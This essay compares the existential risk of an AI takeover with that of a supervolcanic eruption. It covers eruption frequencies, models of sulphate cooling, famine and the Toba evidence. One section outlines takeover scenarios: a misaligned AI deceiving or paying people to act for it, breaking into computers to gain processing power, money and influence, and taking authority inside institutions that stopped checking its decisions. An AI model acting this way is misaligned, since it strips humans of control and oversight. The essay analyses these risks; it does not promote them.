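# Is AI Takeover a Larger Existential Risk than a Supervolcanic Eruption?

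## The two threats and what makes a catastrophe existential

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. Researchers study many possible causes, including asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered diseases, supervolcanic eruptions and an artificial intelligence (AI) takeover. A supervolcanic eruption is one of the largest natural disasters the Earth produces, and dozens have happened, though none in recorded history. In an AI takeover, which has never happened, AI systems would gain control over humanity's future against human wishes.

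Writers who have compared the two threats disagree about which is greater. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten for AI and about one in ten thousand for super-eruptions. The economists Noy and Uher (2022), in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, also ranked AI highest of four risks, including supervolcanoes. Poole (2025) took the opposite view in *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, a book review in The Spectator. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) judged the evidence too thin to rank the two threats by probability in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

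The magazine introduced Poole's review with the claim that supervolcanoes and several other catastrophes are "far more likely to destroy the planet" than AI. Poole was reviewing *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Tom Ough's book on people who try to prevent global disasters. He thinks there is no agreed method for estimating the probability of AI doom, and compares the estimates to blindfold darts. He writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) or how one would behave. He suspects that the people worried about AI doom are one more apocalypse cult and overlook the harm AI already does. In a longer version, which The Spectator Australia (2025) ran under the same title, he also objects to Ough's suggestion that rare natural disasters are a problem for later generations, since an eruption could happen tomorrow.

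He is right that an eruption could start tomorrow. But at the frequency Willis and colleagues use, once in 15,000 years, the chance of one starting on any particular day is roughly one in five million, so his point corrects a false sense of safety without making the danger large. The review is also inconsistent, because if nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, nobody can say that a volcanic one is far likelier. And the disasters Poole has in mind include "a very bad few decades for billions of people". A super-eruption could well cause that, but this does not settle whether it could cause a loss from which humanity never recovers.

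### What a super-eruption is

Volcanologists grade explosive eruptions on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), on which each step up is a tenfold increase in size. Super-eruptions are the largest class, VEI 8. *No Place to Hide?* (2026), a study of how well different regions would withstand global catastrophes, uses the threshold of 1,000 cubic kilometres of erupted material, about a quarter of the volume of the Grand Canyon. The material comes out within days or weeks. Mount St. Helens in 1980 was a VEI 5 and Mount Pinatubo in 1991 a VEI 6, so the smallest super-eruption would be about a hundred times the size of Pinatubo. A supervolcano is a volcano that has had at least one super-eruption, though it can have small eruptions as well.

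According to Willis and colleagues, nothing suggests that super-eruptions work differently from ordinary explosive ones. Pressure builds in a shallow chamber of magma under brittle rock. When the rock fails, the pressure drops suddenly and gas bubbles fill the magma. This froth shatters as it leaves the ground and drives a column of hot gas and ash more than 35 kilometres up. So much magma escapes in a super-eruption that the roof of the chamber sinks, leaving a wide depression called a caldera.

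Geologists have identified 47 super-eruptions, but the true number is higher because erosion and burial destroy the traces. Humans lived through both the most recent, at Taupō in New Zealand about 26,000 years ago, and the best known, at Toba on the Indonesian island of Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. The Toba eruption left a caldera 100 kilometres long and 40 wide, and its ash fell on up to 4% of the Earth's surface. *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption* (2026) estimates that Toba erupted 2,800 to 5,300 cubic kilometres of material, measured as solid rock, over nine to fourteen days. That makes it the largest eruption of the last 2.6 million years.

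Flows of hot rock and gas destroy everything in their path near the volcano, and ash can bury a continent's farmland. For people on the other side of the world, the greater danger is sulphur dioxide. When it reaches the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, it turns into fine droplets of sulphuric acid that spread around the globe, reflect sunlight and cool the surface for several years. Noy and Uher expect the world to lose one or more growing seasons, a shortfall that could easily exceed the food in storage.

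Super-eruptions are different from flood basalts, which are vast outpourings of lava that go on for hundreds of thousands of years. People who say that volcanoes have caused mass extinctions usually mean flood basalts. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the possible causes, connects flood basalts with three of the five mass extinctions of the past 500 million years and puts the average interval between flood basalts at 20 to 30 million years. No comparable record links super-eruptions to mass extinction.

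### What an AI takeover is

A takeover is defined by control. AI could gain it through a war against robots, as it usually does in films, but control does not require a body. Governments and companies run largely on messages, payments and permissions, all of which software can send. An AI system could pay or deceive people into acting for it, or operate the factories, power grids and weapons that people have connected to networks. It could also come to hold real authority inside an institution whose staff had stopped checking its decisions. Noy and Uher describe a scenario from Ord in which a system breaks into other computers to gain processing power, uses that to obtain money and human help, and then uses both to gain more power.

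Most accounts of an AI takeover begin with misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The system need not hate people or rebel against them. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave the early example of a superintelligence that receives a mathematical problem and converts all the matter in the solar system into a machine for calculating the answer, killing the person who asked. Willis and colleagues describe a slower route, in which harm builds up as people hand more of their critical infrastructure to AI, with no single day on which control clearly passes to it.

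It is less clear how intelligent the system would have to be. *Trust and Cooperation* (2022) argues that the danger lies in power, not in intelligence as such, because a system well below human level could threaten humanity's existence if people put it in charge of something destructive enough. That is true, and it considerably widens the range of AI dangers. But a simple program that launched missiles by mistake would cause a catastrophe without taking over, since it would not control anything afterwards.

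The same distinction excludes other AI disasters from the comparison with volcanoes. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins list three ways AI might lead to a global catastrophe. People could use it to wage more destructive wars, it could speed up dangerous science faster than anyone learns to govern the results, or humans could lose control of a system that outthinks them. Only the loss of control is a takeover. A plague that terrorists designed with a chatbot's help is not one, and neither is a dictatorship whose AI systems obey the dictator. The risk of takeover is therefore smaller than the total risk from AI, and someone could reasonably think that volcanoes are a larger risk than takeover but a smaller risk than AI as a whole.

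### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

The usual definition of an existential catastrophe comes from Bostrom, who sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He called a risk existential if it concerns all of humankind and the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Permanence matters most in this definition. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as endurable, though horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it. But for a single person, he counted a life sentence in prison as terminal, along with death.

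Three kinds of outcome meet this standard. Extinction is the clearest, though researchers differ on its exact definition. Some consider humanity extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain.

The second is a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover. Willis and colleagues use "civilization collapse" for a fairly rapid breakdown of social and political order, generally with mass death, economic decline and the disintegration of governments. Such a collapse becomes an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never rebuild, gradually die out, or are killed by a later disaster that they no longer have the means to ward off. Nobody could tell at the time which outcome would follow, and the RAND team has low confidence in anyone's understanding of how recovery would go.

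The third is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in large numbers and perhaps in comfort, but lose control over their future and never regain it.

A global catastrophe has a lower threshold than an existential one. It does severe harm worldwide, but humanity may recover. Definitions vary widely. One paper for the United Nations, which Willis and colleagues cite, sets the threshold at ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, while forecasters often ask about the death of 10% of all people. Civilisation survived the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920, which killed more than ten million people.

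A super-eruption could, in principle, cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. An AI takeover could cause either of these, or it could leave people alive with no say in what happens next. A super-eruption could not disempower a surviving civilisation in this way, because it would not put anything else in control. Counting only extinction therefore leaves out a possible outcome of takeover that has no volcanic counterpart.

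The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US law that led to the RAND study, defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction. Under that definition, a takeover that left everyone alive but powerless would not qualify. In that study, Willis and colleagues read the term more broadly. Besides deaths, they assessed damage to ecosystems, social stability and human capabilities, which included control over one's own environment. They name "human disempowerment" as a potential result of AI.

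In 2002, Bostrom grouped volcanic eruptions with world wars and epidemics as familiar disasters that had never determined humanity's long-term fate. He thought comet or asteroid impacts had probably been the only significant existential risk before the mid-twentieth century. But geologists have since concluded that super-eruptions are more frequent than they had thought.

### Two factors

The existential risk from either threat is the product of two probabilities:

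*existential risk over a period = chance that the event happens in that period × chance that the event, once it happens, becomes an existential catastrophe*

For volcanoes, the first factor is fairly well known. Geologists can date and count old eruptions, and the frequency that Willis and colleagues use is about 0.7% per century. People disagree about the second factor. Noy and Uher allow that a super-eruption might, at worst, cause an irreversible collapse or extinction, whereas ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that volcanologists doubt any single eruption could cause human extinction. Ord's estimate of one in ten thousand, combined with the 0.7% frequency, implies that about one super-eruption in seventy would be an existential catastrophe. Geological evidence cannot confirm or refute that number, because no super-eruption has struck a world of eight billion people who depend on trade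 for their food.

For AI, both factors are disputed, and their sizes depend on how the event is defined. If the event is the construction of an AI system capable of taking over, the second factor is the chance that the system does so and stays in control. Experts disagree widely about that chance and about whether anyone will build such a system. If the event is a completed takeover, the second factor is close to one, because permanent loss of control over the future is itself a form of existential catastrophe. It is below one only because people might regain control, or because the AI might govern in a way that left humanity's prospects intact. The second factor is this high because of the definition, so it is not evidence that AI is the greater danger. The dispute is then entirely about the first factor, the chance that a takeover happens at all.

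Invented figures show how much the ranking can depend on what one counts. Suppose the chance of a super-eruption this century is 0.7% and the chance of an AI takeover is 0.1%. Suppose also that one super-eruption in 1,000 would cause extinction and one in 100 would cause an existential catastrophe of any form, while one takeover in 500 would cause extinction.

| | Chance of the event | Risk of extinction | Risk of any existential catastrophe |
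|---|---|---|---|
| Super-eruption | 0.7% | 7 in a million | 70 in a million |
| AI takeover | 0.1% | 2 in a million | about 1,000 in a million |

On these figures, volcanoes are the larger risk if only extinction counts, and AI is larger by a wide margin if disempowerment counts too. But if the chance of a takeover were 10% and the other figures stayed the same, AI's extinction risk would be 200 in a million, well above the volcanic figure. Given these assumptions about what follows each event, the choice of definition changes the order only for someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely.

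## How often super-eruptions happen and how much they cool the planet

The estimate of a roughly 0.7% chance of a super-eruption this century comes from geologists' counts of past eruptions. Geologists find a deposit of ash and pumice, date it, estimate its mass and enter the eruption in a database. If the database were complete, they could divide the number of years it covers by the number of eruptions to get the average interval. But it has large gaps, and the estimate depends heavily on how researchers allow for them.

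### Counting eruptions that left few traces

Erosion and burial hide some old eruptions, and mountain-building hides others by folding their ash into other rock. Deligne, Coles and Sparks (2010), in *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions*, found that under-reporting in the record of the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years since the last ice age, was high and fairly steady until about AD 1 and then fell. Even within the last thousand years, the chance that a large eruption was recorded varies by period and region, according to Rougier, Sparks and Cashman (2018), in *Regional and global under-recording of large explosive eruptions*.

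Eruptions missing from the geological record make the average interval between super-eruptions look too long. In 2004, Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer used 42 super-eruptions from the past 36 million years to estimate an interval of between 45,000 and 714,000 years. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, estimated 17,000 years. They objected to the earlier estimate because nobody knows how many eruptions are missing from so long a record, and because the rate may have changed, since the 36 million years include two clusters of very large eruptions.

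Rougier and colleagues worked instead from 1,379 eruptions of the past 100,000 years. They measured size by erupted mass, on a scale where magnitude 8 means a trillion tonnes, about the same as the VEI 8 threshold. For each size class, they plotted the running total of eruptions against time. The plot is a straight line if eruptions happen at a steady rate and all of them are recorded. It bends at the point before which many eruptions are missing from the record. They kept only the data after the bend, which for most sizes covered about the last 2,000 years. For the largest eruptions, they kept the full 100,000 years.

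They also found that far too many eruptions had whole-number magnitudes, partly because the compilers had entered 163 eruptions with a known VEI but no measured magnitude at the bottom of their class. A VEI 7 eruption was recorded as 7.0, though it could have been anything up to 7.9. The team grouped the magnitudes around whole numbers to limit the error. They then fitted a smooth curve of frequency against size, treating eruptions as random events with a constant average rate, and read off the frequency at magnitude 8.

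The team's estimate of 17,000 years between super-eruptions has a wide 95% interval, from 5,200 to 48,000 years. The record held only four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5, about a third of what the curve predicted, and the team thinks several more remain unidentified. The estimate therefore depends heavily on smaller eruptions. That is reasonable if super-eruptions are ordinary explosive eruptions on a larger scale, as Willis and colleagues also think. If the largest eruptions have different causes, the curve is a poor guide to them and the true average time between them could be longer.

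### The chance per century

The interval of 15,000 years that Willis and colleagues use, which they describe as an approximate minimum, corresponds to an annual probability of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. To convert this to a century, take the chance that a hundred years pass with no super-eruption and subtract it from one:

*chance per century = 1 − (1 − 0.000067)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0067*

That is 0.67%, or about 1 in 150. An interval of 17,000 years gives 0.59%, or about 1 in 170. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate.

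The last super-eruption was about 26,000 years ago, but that does not make the next one overdue. If eruptions come at random, once every 17,000 years on average, about one gap in five lasts 26,000 years or more, and the chance of an eruption in the coming century is the same however long it has been since the last one. Rougier and colleagues prefer to give annual probabilities partly because people easily mistake an average interval for a timetable.

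Magnitude 7 eruptions, one class below super-eruptions, are much more common, and geologists can also use ice cores to estimate how often they happen. Snow falling on Greenland and Antarctica carries sulphate from distant eruptions, and the layers of ice preserve it in order, so a core can hold evidence of an eruption whose ash nobody has found. Researchers have to infer the size of the eruption, however, because the core records sulphur and not rock. Ice cores suggest a one-in-six chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years, according to the University of Cambridge. Its researcher Lara Mani gave the figure when she and a colleague published *Huge volcanic eruptions* in Nature (Cassidy and Mani, 2022). The most recent magnitude 7 eruption was Tambora, in Indonesia, in 1815.

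A one-in-six chance per century is at the high end of the estimates. It corresponds to an eruption about every 550 years, whereas Rougier and colleagues estimate one of magnitude 7 or above every 1,200 years. The estimates are below, with ranges in brackets.

| Size | Estimate | Average interval (years) | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-eruption | Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer | 45,000 to 714,000 | 0.01% to 0.2% |
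| Super-eruption | Rougier and colleagues | 17,000 (5,200 to 48,000) | 0.6% (0.2% to 1.9%) |
| Super-eruption | Willis and colleagues | 15,000 | 0.67% |
| Magnitude 7 and above | Rougier and colleagues | 1,200 (680 to 2,100) | 8% (5% to 14%) |
| VEI 7 | Willis and colleagues | 500 to 1,000 | 10% to 18% |
| Magnitude 7 | Cassidy and Mani | about 550 | 17% |

Anyone who quotes the one-in-six figure for super-eruptions is therefore overstating their frequency about 25 times.

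### How sulphur cools the planet

The sulphur dioxide that an eruption lifts into the stratosphere reacts with water and with hydroxyl, a highly reactive molecule that is scarce in the air, and over some weeks forms acid droplets that reflect sunlight. No rain falls in the stratosphere to wash the droplets out. After a tropical eruption, the air carries them towards the poles, and within a year or two they sink into the lower atmosphere, where rain soon removes them.

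The cooling outlasts the droplets because the oceans regain heat slowly. In simulations from *Radiative forcing by super-volcano eruptions* (Enger, Graversen and Theodorsen, 2024), the droplets were nearly gone after three years, but temperatures were still recovering after twenty.

Cooling increases less than proportionally with the amount of sulphur, partly because larger eruptions make larger droplets. In a dense cloud, droplets collide and merge, and new acid condenses on existing ones. A droplet with twice the radius holds eight times as much acid but presents only four times the area to the sun, so each tonne of acid blocks about half as much light. Larger droplets are also heavier and fall out of the stratosphere sooner. A very large eruption can also use up the available hydroxyl, which slows the conversion of the remaining gas to acid.

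Droplets also have a warming effect, because they absorb heat that would otherwise escape from the Earth. This warming depends much less on droplet size than the cooling from reflected sunlight does, and the two cancel out at a radius of about 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). A haze of larger droplets would warm the planet.

### How large the droplets grow

The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo put about 18 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about 0.3°C. Its droplets reached an average radius of about 0.55 micrometres. Nobody has measured the droplets from an eruption that released more sulphur. Estimates for Toba run from 70 million to 6.6 billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and modellers often use 2 billion.

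McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues (2024), in *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?*, set out to find how much the unknown droplet size matters. They ran a climate model with 28 combinations of sulphur mass and droplet size, from Pinatubo's 18 million tonnes up to 2 billion. They related the two by a power law:

*droplet radius = Pinatubo's radius × (mass of sulphur dioxide ÷ Pinatubo's mass)ᵏ*

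If k is 0, all the extra sulphur goes into new droplets, which stay as small as Pinatubo's. If k is 1/3, the number of droplets stays the same and all the extra sulphur makes them larger. The team considered values outside this range implausible. For an eruption of 2 billion tonnes, the results ranged from about 11°C of cooling to about 2°C of warming, depending on droplet size.

McGraw and colleagues then used a more detailed model, which simulates how droplets form, merge and grow, to estimate k. They got about 1/4, meaning the radius rises with the fourth root of the mass. An eruption with 111 times Pinatubo's sulphur would have droplets of about 1.8 micrometres, a little over three times as large as Pinatubo's.

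They also showed that droplet size accounts for most of the disagreement among earlier models, which gave peak radii from 0.75 to 1.87 micrometres for the same 2 billion tonnes. When they ran their own model with the sulphur masses and droplet sizes from the earlier studies, they got nearly the same temperatures as those studies, but they could not reproduce the temperatures using the masses alone.

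To narrow the range, the researchers used Samalas, an Indonesian volcano that erupted in 1257 and released about 120 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Four tree-ring reconstructions give an average summer cooling of 1.03°C over northern land. Simulations with small droplets produced much more cooling than this, and those that matched the reconstructions used droplet radii between 0.86 and 1.22 micrometres. For Pinatubo, the researchers allowed radii between 0.45 and 0.65 micrometres. They drew four curves through these ranges and extended them to super-eruptions.

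| Curve | Radius after Pinatubo (micrometres) | Radius after Samalas (micrometres) | Approximate peak cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest droplets | 0.65 | 1.22 | 0.5°C |
| Best estimate | 0.55 | 1.04 | 1°C |
| Smallest droplets | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.5°C |
| Slowest growth | 0.65 | 0.86 | 5°C |

On the best-estimate curve, cooling peaks at an injection of only 200 million tonnes, a tenth of the usual Toba figure. Beyond that, extra sulphur makes the droplets so large that the cooling weakens, and it turns into warming before 1 billion tonnes. McGraw and colleagues therefore consider cooling of more than 1.5°C unlikely "no matter how massive the stratospheric injection". Only the curve with the slowest droplet growth exceeds 1.5°C, and it assumes that Pinatubo's droplets were as large as the evidence allows and that Samalas's were as small as it allows. McGraw and colleagues call cooling of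 more than 5°C highly unlikely, though they tested nothing above 2 billion tonnes.

Droplet radii on the best-estimate curve grow with almost the cube root of the mass, the fastest growth the team considered possible, but their own detailed model gave the fourth root. With fourth-root growth, the cooling still levels off at around 300 million tonnes, but an eruption of 2 billion tonnes would cool the planet moderately instead of warming it. The levelling-off is therefore better supported than the 1.5°C limit. The simulations with fixed droplet sizes also left out the faster fall of large droplets, and McGraw and colleagues say that nobody has established whether droplets above 2 micrometres can stay in the stratosphere.

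The Toba eruption provides only a weak check on estimates of cooling, because evidence from a few sites cannot establish how global temperature changed. McGraw and colleagues simulated the eruption with three droplet sizes, which produced strong cooling, moderate cooling and moderate warming. Only the strong cooling conflicted with sediments from Lake Malawi in East Africa, where a drop of more than 4°C should have killed organisms that in fact survived. Archaeologists have also found evidence that people lived through the eruption at sites in India and South Africa.

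### Models with stronger cooling, and objections

Several models have produced far more cooling than McGraw and colleagues expect. Robock and colleagues in 2009 and Osipov and colleagues in 2020 both simulated more than 8°C for tropical super-eruptions. Jones and colleagues found 10.7°C in 2005 by simulating haze a hundred times thicker than Pinatubo's. Timmreck and colleagues, who simulated the growth of the droplets, found 3.5°C in 2010 for an eruption of 1.7 billion tonnes.

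Enger and colleagues used a different climate model from McGraw's and simulated releases of up to 3 billion tonnes. They too found that cooling approaches a limit, but theirs was about 12°C, eight times McGraw's. Both papers attribute the uncertainty to the steps in which sulphur dioxide becomes a haze of droplets. Enger and colleagues compared their results with earlier ones and found that models differ most in these steps, while giving largely similar temperature drops for a given loss of solar energy. They also concluded that scaling up the haze from a smaller eruption, as in the 10.7°C simulation, is not good enough.

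Volcanologists have also objected to the low ceiling. One objection is that tree rings can blur a short cold spell and understate how cold the worst summer was, because a tree's growth depends partly on conditions in earlier years. If Samalas cooled the world more than the tree rings indicate, its droplets were smaller than McGraw and colleagues inferred, and the ceiling is too low. They acknowledge part of this problem, noting that most of the reconstructions put the coldest summer a year or two later than the simulations do, possibly because the trees responded late.

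Some tree-ring records also show more than 1.5°C of summer cooling after an eruption in about 540 that was much smaller than a super-eruption. These records are weaker evidence against the 1.5°C ceiling than they seem, because they come mostly from northern land in summer. The ceiling applies to the global average, which includes the oceans, and oceans cool less.

The height of the gas also affects how long the droplets stay up. McGraw and colleagues gave their simulated clouds the same pattern of spread as Pinatubo's, but a super-eruption might well behave differently. Sources disagree about the effect of latitude. *Volcanic winters have happened before*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that eruptions at high latitudes may cool up to seven times as much, but 82 simulations that Enger and colleagues re-examined tended to show a weaker peak effect for eruptions far from the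 equator.

Willis and colleagues say that a super-eruption can last for days, weeks or possibly years, sometimes with interruptions. Several releases of gas spread over years would each form smaller droplets than a single release of the same total amount, and would therefore cool the planet more per tonne. This is a serious gap in the argument when it is applied to long eruptions. It matters less for Toba if that eruption lasted only nine to fourteen days, because the gas takes weeks to turn into acid and the separate releases would have merged into one cloud.

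These objections don't show that cooling would be extreme, but they do make 1.5°C look more like a plausible estimate than a hard limit. In Younger's article for NASA, Luis Millán, a NASA atmospheric scientist who wasn't involved in McGraw's study, called for a comprehensive comparison of models and for laboratory work on droplet size. McGraw and colleagues similarly want several models to simulate identical eruptions.

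### What a ceiling on cooling would mean

If cooling does level off, the size of an eruption is a poor guide to its effect on the climate. Cooling depends on the amount of sulphur rather than the volume of rock, and above a few hundred million tonnes, more sulphur might add little. A magnitude 7 eruption rich in sulphur could then cool the world about as much as a super-eruption, and magnitude 7 eruptions are 14 to 25 times as frequent. *Volcanic winters have happened before* estimates the risk of cooling directly, using a model it describes as crude, and puts the chance of at least 1°C over land at about 1 in 500 per year. That is 18% per century, far above the chance of a super-eruption. A super-eruption would still be much worse for the region around it.

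Eruptions can also harm distant crops by reducing rainfall. Raiter, McGraw and Polvani (2025) simulated eruptions of up to 160 million tonnes of sulphur (320 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide). They suggest that the most significant effect of a very large eruption might be a severe loss of rainfall rather than extreme cold, although rainfall recovers sooner than temperature. However, in a separate paper, McGraw and Polvani (2025) conclude that volcanic effects on rainfall are probably modest nearly everywhere. They point out that trees sensitive to rainfall show nothing unusual across the largest eruption event of the last 6,000 years. No super-eruption occurred in that period, so this evidence does not rule out a severe drought after one.

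## Whether a super-eruption could end humanity

Far from the volcano, the main danger from a super-eruption is hunger. Whether one could end humanity therefore depends on how much food the world would lose and how people would react to the shortage.

### From lost harvests to famine

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the food loss after a super-eruption. The closest substitutes are studies of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight much as volcanic droplets do. In 2020, Jägermeyr and colleagues simulated a limited war between India and Pakistan that cooled the world by 1.8°C and reduced rainfall by 8% for five years. Crop production fell by about 11% worldwide, and by 20% to 50% north of the latitude of Cairo. The simulated cooling is slightly more than the 1.5°C McGraw and colleagues consider likely after even the largest eruption, so if they are right, 11% is a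 reasonable first guess for the worldwide loss.

Models with stronger cooling imply far larger losses. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than two billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States, as ÓhÉigeartaigh reports. They also calculated how much food would be available if people shared it equally, ate the crops they now feed to animals and wasted nothing at home. With these measures, the worst India–Pakistan war they considered would leave about 2,380 kilocalories per person per day, enough for everyone to live on, so most of the two billion deaths would come from a failure to share and adapt. The war between Russia and the United States would leave about 1,080 kilocalories, too little to keep everyone alive however people divided it.

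Soot from either war would stay in the stratosphere longer than an eruption's acid droplets, so an eruption with the same peak cooling would probably ruin fewer harvests. But an eruption also buries farmland in ash, and *No Place to Hide?* warns that it could disrupt the African and Asian monsoons.

Governments could turn a food shortage into a famine by restricting trade. About two-thirds of countries import more food than they export, according to *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* (2025). When harvests fail, prices rise, and exporting countries may ban exports to protect their own people. The poorest importers then cannot buy food that still exists. A wider breakdown of trade would also cut off the fuel and fertiliser that industrial farms depend on, so countries that normally feed themselves could go hungry too. An eruption near a busy shipping route, such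 as the Strait of Malacca, could cause such a breakdown even if it hardly cooled the planet.

After Tambora erupted in 1815, Europe avoided famine only because it could import grain from Russia, according to *No Place to Hide?* A super-eruption might leave no region with grain to spare. People could replace some of the lost crops with seaweed, or with protein from microbes that feed on methane, but only if they had planned the farms and factories in advance.

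Famine has often contributed to the collapse of states, though the outcome depends on politics as well as the weather. During a cold period that began in AD 536, societies with broad political participation tended to cope better. Nobody knows whether a global civilisation would survive several years of hunger.

Extinction would require many more deaths than collapse. Five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive, and a famine that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave eight million. Some researchers use a population below 5,000 as the threshold for extinction. A disaster would have to kill all but about one in 1.6 million people to reach it, including nearly everyone who fishes, herds or farms for themselves in the warmest parts of the world.

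### Whether Toba nearly killed everyone

The idea that a super-eruption could nearly end humanity comes in large part from the Toba eruption. In 1998, the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed that Toba caused a volcanic winter and a human population bottleneck, a crash in numbers that leaves later generations with little genetic diversity. *Supervolcanic eruption* (Sparks, 2022) gives a version of this account, in which the globe cooled by 3°C to 5°C for several years and the loss of plant and animal life was devastating. It adds that some researchers believe the eruption brought humans to the brink of extinction.

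Mud from Lake Chala, a crater lake on the border between Kenya and Tanzania, is strong evidence against a long climate disruption after the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago. A dark layer settles in the lake during the wetter months. In the cool, dry season, wind and falling temperatures mix the water and bring up nutrients that feed algae, which leave a light layer. *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption* describes a 0.3-millimetre deposit of Toba's volcanic glass among these layers, with those of the following years directly above it. The first dry season after the eruption left a thick light layer, which indicates cooling and deep mixing, and the next rains were poor. The disturbance lasted at most about 18 months.

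The researchers estimated the cooling from how deeply the lake had mixed. Cooling of more than about 2°C would have mixed the water to the bottom and replaced the fine annual layers of sediment with coarse bands, but the layers stayed intact, even in a colder period long after the eruption. The chemical traces of mixing just after Toba reached only about a quarter of their full range over the 450 years studied. If those traces increase roughly in proportion to cooling, Toba cooled the region by less than 1°C, and the researchers' best estimate of the maximum is about 0.5°C. They think the eruption is unlikely to have significantly affected people in Africa.

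Evidence from one lake near the equator cannot show how cold the rest of the world became. The glass's position in its annual layer also suggests that Toba erupted during the northern winter, which would have sent more of the haze over the northern continents and cooled them more than Africa. However, ice cores also suggest that the cooling was moderate. They contain a layer of sulphate, probably from Toba, which implies that the eruption released about 400 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, a fifth of the amount modellers often use. The link to Toba is tentative because nobody has found its glass in the ice.

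Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, found that people lived in the region both before and after the eruption. The main evidence that Toba may have emptied a region comes from south-east Arabia, where *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* (2026) reports a gap in the archaeological record between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, with different stone tools before and after it. The paper suggests that Toba could be a key factor. But the gap seems to begin about 6,000 years before the eruption and lasts until about 14,000 years after it, so a few cold years cannot explain most of it. Arabia may instead have been too dry to live in.

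The genetic evidence is also weak. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) points out that most great apes show no bottleneck at the time of the eruption. The possible exceptions are eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans, and the orangutans lived on the same island as the volcano. A volcanic winter that nearly killed off humans across several climates should have left clearer marks on other apes. Archaeological evidence cannot rule out a short, severe population crash followed by a quick recovery, but few researchers now think one is needed to explain the evidence, and ÓhÉigeartaigh considers a near-extinction unlikely.

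The severity of the eruption that humans survived is less certain. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba’s last volcanic activity* (2023) argues that the volcano's main active phase probably consisted of six eruptions over about 10,000 years. If much of the ash attributed to one eruption came from the others, people survived a smaller eruption than the largest estimates suggest.

We have more detailed evidence of how foragers coped with a later eruption. *Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe in mid-Holocene Japan* (2026) uses statistical models to trace the population of Japan around an enormous eruption 7,300 years ago. The population collapsed in the areas next to the volcano, but some populations not much further away grew, and some distant ones suffered.

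### What the survival record implies

If every super-eruption ended humanity, the risk of extinction would equal the chance of an eruption, about 0.67% per century. The length of time that humans have survived natural dangers shows that the risk of extinction has been much lower.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. At one super-eruption every 15,000 years, the species has lived through about 20. If each had the same probability *p* of causing extinction, then:

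*chance of surviving all 20 = (1 − p)²⁰*

Humanity's chance of surviving its past super-eruptions falls to 5% when *p*, the chance that any one of them would end humanity, is about 14%. A higher *p* would mean that humanity was very lucky to survive. Multiplying 14% by the 0.67% chance of a super-eruption per century gives an upper bound on the extinction risk of about 0.1% per century, at 95% confidence.

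Geologists have not identified 20 super-eruptions from this period, and the true number could be quite different, but this hardly affects the cap per century. If super-eruptions happened only once every 48,000 years, the longest interval in Rougier and colleagues' range, humans would have survived about six, and the cap per eruption would rise to 39%. But an eruption in the next century would also be less likely, so the cap per century would still be about 0.08%.

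Ord's estimate implies that about 1.5% of super-eruptions would cause an existential catastrophe of any kind. If that share caused extinction, humans would have had a 74% chance of surviving all 20. The record is therefore compatible with his estimate, but it is also compatible with a chance of zero.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the length of the record alone to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. They assumed a constant annual extinction rate, *μ*. The chance of surviving for *T* years is then:

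*chance of survival = e^(−μT)*

A high rate makes long survival improbable. To find the rate at which survival would have had only a probability *L*, take logarithms and rearrange:

*μ = −ln(L) ÷ T*

With *T* at 200,000 years and *L* at one in ten, the rate is 2.3 ÷ 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 per year. With *L* at one in a million, it is 13.8 ÷ 200,000, or about 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the natural extinction rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. A longer record gives tighter bounds.

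| Start of the record | Length (years) | Probable bound per year | Near-certain bound per year | Probable bound per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early modern humans in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 0.11% |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 0.07% |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 0.01% |

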